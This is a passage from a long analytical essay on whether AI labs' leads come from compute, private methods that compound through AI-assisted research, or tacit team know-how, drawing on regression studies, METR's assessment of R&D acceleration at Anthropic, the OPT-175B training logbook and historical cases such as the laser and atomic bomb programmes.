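| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 2–22 |
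| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

(The ranges follow from the paper's standard errors and treat 0.789 as exact, so the true ranges are wider.)

The paper's 61-fold spread is between Nvidia and the small developers. The gap between Nvidia and DeepSeek, the lowest of the ten named developers, is about 27-fold. Models from the same developer also differ a lot. After the regression accounts for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. If a developer's own models vary this much, it cannot reliably apply its secret sauce to every model.

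A Shapley decomposition divides the regression's R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains, among compute, developer and period (shared progress). Some developers mostly train large models, so compute and developer overlap, and the rise in R² from adding one depends on whether the regression already includes the other. The Shapley method therefore adds the three factors in every possible order and averages the rise for each. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation and 47% remains unexplained. For the ten major developers alone, compute explains 45%. Depending on the sample, developer effects account for 14–34% and shared progress for 3–10%.

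The headline result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues added up the parts of the equation for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the developers 0.3. The individual model effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from its compute and developer.

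Methods mattered more below the frontier. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, and the paper attributes the drop about equally to shared progress and private techniques. It concludes that private techniques do more to produce small, efficient models than to advance the frontier.

### How far the result can be trusted

The frontier result describes growth over time, whereas a hidden lead is a difference between rivals at one time. A 5,000-fold increase in compute will outweigh almost any secret. But having three times a rival's compute adds only 0.38 in log-odds by the study's estimate, while the effects for Microsoft and Meta differ by 0.87. A lab's methods could therefore explain its present lead even if compute explains most of its progress since 2023.

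The study also doesn't establish whether the labs that matter most here have a secret sauce. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that they fit either a huge advantage over small developers or none. The same is true of DeepSeek, though its range is much narrower. The small developers are also a strange baseline. The study found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard, so many entries are adapted versions of another developer's model. A small developer that adapts a Llama model inherits whatever Meta did well.

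The compute figures for 16 models, including large closed ones, are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and the study describes them as highly uncertain. An error in them would have to be very large to reverse the main result. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute that the study assumes, the growth in compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

The estimate of β may matter more. It fell from 0.789 to 0.467 when the analysis included only the 61 larger models from major developers. At that value, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or roughly 70%, and shared progress accounts for most of the rest. Errors in the compute estimates would push β down, and the sample is small, so the lower value isn't necessarily better. But these models are the closest in size to those at the frontier, and compute explains less of their progress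 than the headline result suggests.

A regression can also err in the other direction, by attributing to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. Labs usually save their largest training runs for the recipes that did best in smaller tests, so models with more compute probably have better methods as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill on how this kind of correlation distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. Including developer effects in the regression corrects for this bias only if each lab's advantage stays the same over time.

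The developer effect covers much more than secret algorithms, as the authors acknowledge. Their definition includes high-quality data, good engineering and the use of stronger teacher models. The compute formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so a developer that specialises in distilling small models will look remarkably efficient. The 50-fold fall in compute ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by compressing a larger model. A developer can also raise its effect by training on material that resembles the test.

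Data alone could explain a good part of these differences. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have room for more text of lower quality. Still, two labs with identical algorithms could get quite different developer effects if one has better data. Better data is also a private advantage, but it needs different protection, and a rival may be able to overcome it by spending money.

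Mertens and colleagues checked several of these points. Removing the 16 models with outside estimates makes DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. Compute still contributes most to the improvement, at 1.5 in log-odds against 0.7 for shared progress, although the parts in the paper's table don't add up to the stated total. Finer time periods and other ways of transforming the scores left the developer effects much the same. The effect of compute did not change significantly from one period to the next. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was lower but still 73–75%. These checks make it unlikely that the main result depends on one arbitrary choice, but none separates the effect of algorithms from the effects of data or distillation.

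They also address their decision to leave out reasoning models, which use a lot of compute both in training and when answering questions. With the ten excluded models added back, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, though scale is still the largest factor. This matters more now than it did in March 2025, because reasoning models now dominate the frontier.

### Evidence from newer models

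The link between training compute and capability has weakened since the period the study covers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason. Using the Mertens equation to rank OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

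Defenders of the compute view can reply that what decides how well a lab does is its total compute, including what it uses for experiments, rather than the compute in its training runs alone. OpenAI needed compute for the experiments and post-training that made GPT-5 possible. In September 2025, Epoch AI explained the dip in training compute and said it expected GPT-6 to reverse it. This version of the view is more plausible but harder to test, because outsiders rarely know how a lab divides its chips.

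The closest recent comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Anthropic had started the year with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, so the similar scores suggest that it used its compute somewhat better. But it was also closing the gap in compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

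These figures fit the view that compute decides, but cause and effect could also run the other way. A lab with better methods can build better products, win more customers and raise the money to buy more chips. Its share of compute would then partly reflect methods it kept private a year or two earlier.

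## The view that private methods give a growing lead

A lab can also use its better methods to find further improvements. Analysts who stress this expect the gaps between labs to widen in ways that would mostly not show up in a comparison of published models, such as the one by Mertens and colleagues.

### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He urged American labs to protect their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets from Chinese spies. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, but Aschenbrenner thought protecting the secrets was "arguably even more important right now". He argued that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not have helped China much, whereas the labs were already working on the methods they would need for artificial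 general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

He estimates that better methods improve compute efficiency about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), and that changes that let models make fuller use of their abilities add more. Until a couple of years before the essay, labs published nearly all of this, so open models were good and a company's position depended mostly on how much money it had raised and how many chips it had bought. With the leading labs no longer publishing and universities contributing little, he expects each lab to keep its own gains. American labs would then be years ahead of Chinese ones, an advantage "easily" worth 10 to 100 times the compute. For comparison, he guesses that export controls raise Chinese labs' compute costs about threefold.

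At 3.2-fold a year, a lab needs two years of progress that rivals do not share to gain a tenfold advantage, and four years to gain a hundredfold advantage. His additional gains would shorten those periods, but the claim still holds only if labs keep a lot of work secret for a long time.

He also argues that no amount of compute can replace some secrets. Labs were running out of new text to train on, and he expected extra chips to stop helping once labs hit this "data wall". A lab would then need a new approach, perhaps based on reinforcement learning or on training data that models write themselves, and rivals without one would be stuck.

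Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement that seemed to rule graphite out. The German project had no other figures to check it against and chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. But the secret mattered so much only because Bothe had made an error, which a careful second measurement could have corrected.

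Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a more general reason why a method can be worth more than a model. A thief who steals weights gets one model that works immediately, whereas stealing a method gives the thief what they call a "generative advantage", because it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each new generation of language models much more useful.

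They add that methods differ in how easily they transfer to other kinds of model and in how long they stay valuable. A method loses its value when something better replaces it or when a rival discovers it independently, which may take weeks or years. A generative advantage therefore lasts for many model generations only if the secret method keeps its value that long.

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that labs would publish less and that reinforcement learning would produce the next big advance, which turned out to be reasoning models. But he also expected a few American labs to be "way ahead", and the public evidence does not show that. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and DeepSeek had 1,424.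 By the usual formula for such ratings, a 79-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

Arena is a blunt measure, since people may not notice which model is better at difficult research. Aschenbrenner's prediction also applied only if the labs kept their secrets, and he thought they were leaking badly. The close scores are therefore evidence against a large lead in practice, but we can't infer from them how large a lead would be without the leaks.

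### How a lead could compound

A lab can widen its lead by accumulating private improvements whose effects multiply, or by using a better internal model to speed up its search for new methods.

Suppose that two labs have equal compute and equally good methods, and that one of them finds a private method every six months that cuts the compute it needs by a factor of 1.2. If it keeps them all secret and their effects are independent, its efficiency multiplier after n discoveries is

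M = 1.2^n.

That comes to 2.1 after two years and 3.0 after three. But the savings from different methods overlap. In the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the combined gain was about two thirds of what multiplying the separate gains would give, on a logarithmic scale. If the lab's methods overlap to the same degree, its multiplier after three years is 2.1.

A lab's lead shrinks as rivals learn its secret methods. If the lab finds two methods a year, each with a multiplier of 1.2, and its rival learns each one a year later, the lab never has more than two that the rival lacks, and its combined multiplier stays at 1.2², or 1.44. It has to keep finding new methods just to maintain that lead. For the lead to grow, the lab must find methods faster, find better ones or keep them secret for longer.

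An internal model could help it find them faster. Suppose that a rival using public tools improves its methods threefold a year. The leader has an internal model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast in the first year. The resulting improvements lead to a better model, which makes research twice as fast in the second year. The leader's advantage after two years is

M = 3^(1.5 + 2) / 3^(1 + 1) = 3^1.5 = 5.2.

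This result depends on the difference between the two labs' research speeds. If AI doubles the speed of both, the leader's multiplier stays the same and its lead time halves, because the rival needs three months to make progress that used to take six.

The lead can also shrink. Suppose that ideas get harder to find, so that a year of research adds a fixed amount to a lab's efficiency instead of a fixed percentage. The leader starts at 2, the rival starts at 1, and each adds 1 a year. After t years,

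M = (2 + t) / (1 + t),

which is 1.5 after one year and 1.25 after three. The leader is still exactly a year ahead, but a year is worth less and less. Even if an internal model lets the leader work 1.5 times as fast for good, its multiplier drifts down from 2 towards 1.5.

| Assumptions | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private 1.2-fold gain every six months | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
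| As in the first row, but gains overlap | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| As in the first row, but rivals get each method after a year | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Internal model speeds up research 1.5×, then 2×, then 2.5× | 1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 27 |
| Ideas get harder to find, both labs equally fast | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Ideas get harder to find, leader 1.5× as fast | 2 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.63 |

One equation covers both effects. Let A be the efficiency of a lab's methods, and suppose that

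growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how strongly better methods speed up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the lab that is ahead also grows faster, and its multiplier rises. If β is larger, the multiplier falls. Outsiders have no good estimate of either number for a frontier lab, so the case for a growing lead rests mostly on reports of what the labs' internal models can do and how much they speed up research.

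### Models that only their makers can use

The main commentary on unreleased AI models is AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Delaney and Acharya. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. Delaney and Acharya write that every major model spends months inside its company before release. IAPS, the policy institute that published *Scaling Securely*, says the period is weeks.

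Some of the delay is for safety testing, but Delaney and Acharya think commercial motives will matter more as models get better at research. A company that sells access to a model that can do research gives its competitors the same help it gets. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that only its employees could use. Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and suggest that companies may never release some important systems. They do not estimate how large the gap was in 2025.

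Anthropic's unreleased models have since produced results that give outsiders some idea of their strength. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. In a note, Vassilevska Williams credits an internal Anthropic model with the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. That month Anthropic also announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal model had needed less than half an hour to trace the unexplained numbers behind widely used American cryptography standards to an ordinary random number generator.

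Harder results followed. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, based on an internal model's work, about lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Two days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper that uses a counterexample to settle the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

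Experts had failed to solve some of these problems for decades, so the models behind the results are clearly very capable. Their lead over public models is much harder to judge, because nobody has published a test of a public model on the same problems with the same amount of computing time. Anthropic also chose which successes to announce, and some of the internal models may have been early versions of ones it soon released. Rivals now know what such a model can do, but they can't learn from the announcements how Anthropic built it.

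### What AI-assisted research adds

Solving a mathematical problem is different from improving the next model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, it proposed measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of research and development that AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August.

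The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, though it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

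Claude's 26% share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research became. If those tasks took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Another problem is that Claude both studied and rated its own contribution.

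The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

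The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

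METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. That is consistent with a lead that compounds through methods. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. If OpenAI has sped up as much, Anthropic has not gained on it. In September, the two companies' best models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index.

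Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic believes it has secrets worth protecting, even from readers who would see only an evaluator's description. It also has commercial reasons to be cautious, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

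An earlier report shows how much a public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a separate review of the report's section on automated R&D, METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

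Google DeepMind's accounts are harder to reconcile. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a significant factor in the lab's better competitive position, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

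Something may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing research help that had not yet affected the index. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while a lab's chief has a reason to sound optimistic in an interview. Neither statement compares DeepMind with other labs.

### How fast the feedback might become

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

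If they are right, λ could soon be much larger than today's evidence suggests, and a lab that automated its research a few months before its rivals could gain a lot in that time. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He points out that METR found no clear bottlenecks, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He accepts, though, that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

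The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is a narrow basis for such a large change, particularly if the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. DeepMind's steady index counts against a general acceleration, and in an October test by Epoch AI, two strong models failed to match a recent training method invented by people. Epoch AI's earlier argument about experiments is a deeper reason for doubt. AI can write code and propose ideas faster, but it still has to test them on scarce chips. If experiments take up half of a research project's time, doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

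METR did not find a bottleneck, which is some evidence against this worry. But a bottleneck may appear only once AI has taken over most of the other work, and at the lab METR studied, Claude led about a quarter of that work.

### A secret method against more chips

A lab with a private method and a model that helps it find more may still fall behind a rival with more chips. In the example with a 1.2-fold gain every six months, the lab's advantage after two years is at most 2.1-fold. That would not make up for the 2.8-fold difference in compute between OpenAI and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025.

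People who expect growing leads can reply that a better method raises the value of every chip a lab buys later, so a rival must keep buying chips at least as fast to stay ahead. If the method also speeds up research, its advantage could outgrow a fixed gap in compute, as in the example where the advantage reaches 5.2 in two years.

Better judgement could also make experiments less of a constraint, because a lab that chooses its experiments well needs to run fewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A model that went on to make better choices than researchers would save compute, though matching their choices does not by itself do so.

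The reply is convincing for labs of similar size, but much less so when one lab has ten times the compute of another. Automated researchers need chips, so a lab with more of them can run more copies, give each one longer to think and test more of their ideas. Aschenbrenner expects labs to be under "overwhelming pressure" to use the data centres that serve their customers for automated research. He also thinks China may be able to build more computing capacity than the United States, and warns that it might then need only to steal enough to catch up on models in order to win.

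## The view that know-how lives in people and teams

Some analysts think that much of a lab's lead consists of tacit knowledge, the skills that staff have not written down. On this view, that knowledge is harder for a rival to get than chips, which it can buy with enough money, or methods, which it can copy once it knows them.

### Where the idea comes from

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how they stay upright, or whose explanation is completely wrong. Polanyi argues that people using a skill concentrate on the whole task and rely on many small movements or clues without attending to them. If they turn their full attention to these details, they can no longer perform the task well. Expert judgement works similarly. A medical student can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook,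 but has to learn to recognise a disease by practising on patients with a teacher.

Polanyi thought people could uncover some of this knowledge, for example by studying a cyclist's movements. But a learner still has to discover how to combine those movements, so written instructions always leave a gap. The size of the gap depends on the skill, and the best evidence comes from attempts to copy difficult technology.

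*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at five North American laboratories. The laser was small, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

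Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories all learned from people who already had one, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and they failed.

Sometimes even the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

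Collins also found ordinary secrecy. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and scientists wrote the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. The study therefore can't fully separate what scientists couldn't explain from what they chose to withhold. The difference matters for hiring because a new employee can reveal a secret in an afternoon, while passing on a skill may take months.

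Collins deliberately chose a new, experimental field in which know-how would be easy to see, so the result may not hold as strongly in other fields. He also accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. A British laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians.

### Copying the atomic bomb

Building a frontier model takes far more people and equipment than building a laser, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. For a study included in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and examined how other countries had acquired the bomb.

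The designers used programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but the programs left out important parts of the physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the test yield came within 25% of it. They relied on experience to decide which parts of a program to trust, and said a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook containing all this knowledge but gave up.

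If written knowledge were enough, a country with the American design should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans did. None of the early programmes managed this:

| Country | First test | Years taken | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
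| Britain | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they helped write from memory |
| France | 1960 | 5 | Some physicists who had worked on bomb materials, but not on design |
| China | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training for engineers, and shredded but legible notes |

The leader of the Soviet project said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number.

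These figures overstate the difficulty of design. Every country on the list also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and some worked with less urgency or money than the Americans. Some designers also had a motive to emphasize the difficulty, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that experience could not replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems. They also note that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and that three of the four countries that later built a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States had.

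Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three physicists with no weapons experience set out to design a bomb using only unclassified information. They produced a design, but this still fits the rest of the evidence, because the Soviet and British teams had the most trouble making the parts.

### What the skill consists of in a training run

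The best public record of this kind of skill in AI comes from Meta, which trained the language model OPT-175B in late 2021 to match OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2022 the company released its notes and full logbook, as Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains. The engineers on call wrote the entries in the 114-page logbook.

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) includes unofficial minutes of a talk by Susan Zhang, who worked on the OPT-175B project. According to the minutes, five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days if nothing went wrong, but they spent the first month on about ten false starts, and the final run took 56 to 63 days. Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the final run made progress only 52–59% of the time. A team that kept the same chips productive 95% of the time would have got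 1.6 to 1.8 times as much training from them. If methods improve threefold a year, skill in running a cluster can be worth as much as a six-month lead in methods.

Much of the trouble concerned the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. It should fall steadily, but it sometimes shot up and stayed there. The engineers could go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and change something before continuing. One option was to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Another was to lower the cap on the gradient, the signal that tells the training program which way to change it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe what they tried:

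| Problem | What the engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | Ran diagnostic tests, removed the bad machines and resumed from the last checkpoint | At least 35 manual restarts in two months, and probably more than 70 automatic ones |
| Loss shooting up | Lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint | Training recovered |
| Instability early in the run | Lowered the cap on the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3 | Training became more stable |
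| Loss shooting up | Switched to a simpler training algorithm | Progress soon stalled, so they switched back |
| Loss shooting up | Reset the loss scale, a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero | Some runs recovered and others did not |

The engineers still had to decide which checkpoint to go back to. They noticed that when the loss shot up, the loss scale tended to crash to zero and the signals in the model's final layer grew sharply. So they looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which those signals would shrink. Anyone can now use this rule, but the engineers had to spot the pattern while a thousand chips were idle or doing useless work.

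Google's engineers handled the same symptom differently when training PaLM. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts that the model's loss spiked about twenty times, and that each time the engineers went back to a checkpoint and skipped some batches of data. According to the minutes of a talk by PaLM's Aakanksha Chowdhery, the spikes seemed to be linked to particular batches.

The OPT engineers also had to judge which experiments to trust. In one series of runs, they changed the settings of the usual training algorithm to try to imitate a simpler one, then found that a setting had not taken effect and the results were worthless. Earlier, a mistake had added extra escape characters to the training data. The model learned to predict these characters, so its loss fell without it learning much more about language, and an inexperienced engineer might have taken this for progress.

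Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because they seemed to cause gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The team reasonably assumed that the same text would cause trouble in their 175-billion-parameter model. But problems do not simply grow with size, since their 66-billion-parameter model was less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one. Zhang said many of the problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scales.

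Google faced a similar problem when it tested settings on a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and then had to guess how to adapt the learning rate for the 540-billion-parameter model. A full run took about two months, so the team could not try every option.

The OPT team settled most of these questions by arguing them out, without a formal process for testing each change. Much like the laser builders, they knew their final recipe worked but could not be sure which parts of it had been necessary.

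### What one person can take to a rival

An engineer who left the OPT team would take much of this knowledge with them. They would recognise the warning signs sooner and know which fixes had failed, something papers seldom report. A good new team could learn much of it by talking to them.

Other knowledge belongs to the team as a whole. If five people reach a decision by debate, each may remember only part of the reasoning. Team members also know whom to ask about a strange result and how far to trust the answer.

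Some know-how is built into tools that a departing engineer has to leave behind. Lockwood, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, says Meta later checked the health of its machines automatically every five minutes and linked these checks to its job scheduler. He thinks this is easier for Meta, which runs its own facilities, than for labs that rely on someone else's. An engineer who moved from Meta to a lab that rents its chips might know which checks to run but lack the access to run them.

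Much of the know-how can be missing even when a large group moves, as the British bomb project shows. Its Los Alamos veterans had worked in many parts of the laboratory and could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. A lab that hires one researcher from a rival will usually get a smaller share of the rival's know-how than Britain got from Los Alamos. The hire helps a lab most if its own staff already have nearly all the other skills, and least if it is a newcomer that needs everything.

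A few researchers may still be far more productive than the rest. But researchers' output depends partly on the colleagues and tools at their lab, and may fall if they leave.

### How much outsiders can learn without help

OPT is evidence against a strong form of this view. Zhang and colleagues largely followed the settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and two years after that paper they had a model that roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks without worked examples in the prompt, though it did somewhat worse with them. None of the laboratories Collins studied got that far by working from a publication. But Meta's researchers already had experience, as the company had trained ordinary models of up to 13 billion parameters and a sparse one of 1.1 trillion.

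Software is also easier to copy than a laser. One British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but never got it to run and gave up. A copy of a training program is identical to the original and will usually behave in much the same way on the same hardware.

MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how skills can turn into "black boxes", products that people buy and use without knowing how to make them. This has happened to many skills in AI. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models with Nvidia's ready-made software and reports that most interruptions came from hardware. Imbue, an AI start-up, published its procedure for turning bare machines into a working cluster with over 12,000 connections, any of which could slow the whole run. In August 2026, Foreman's *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* took about an hour and a half to teach researchers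 how to start a large run and recover from crashes.

Training models still involves trial and error. *LLM-jp* (2024), an account of a Japanese project that trained a 13-billion-parameter model, says the causes of sudden jumps in loss were still not fully understood, but the project met none that it couldn't resolve. This suggests that a team can succeed without knowing why its methods work.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows the risk of relying too much on ready-made equipment and software. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs, but by 1991, after about fifteen years, it still had no practical bomb design. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled staff in particular, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied plutonium.

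DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and its V3 and R1 models were close to the frontier by early 2025. It also reported that it never had to return V3 to an earlier checkpoint during training. DeepSeek could not have done this if frontier know-how took as long to acquire as a weapons designer's. But it grew out of a hedge fund that already ran large clusters, and its staff's backgrounds probably mattered too. Some countries had a similar head start on nuclear weapons because engineers at their power plants already knew how to handle the materials.

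Know-how also goes out of date. The OPT team was surprised to find that the best settings differed between two generations of Nvidia chips, and Zhang expected much of what it had learned about hardware failures to be useless on the next generation. A lab that has just moved to new chips or a much larger run has to learn again. It will probably learn faster than a newcomer, but it has lost some of its old advantage.

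These cases suggest that a competent team with enough chips can get close to the frontier within about two years without help from the leaders. Know-how probably matters more between labs already at the frontier, where a few months make a difference and nobody has published a logbook for a training run of the latest size.

### When AI does the work

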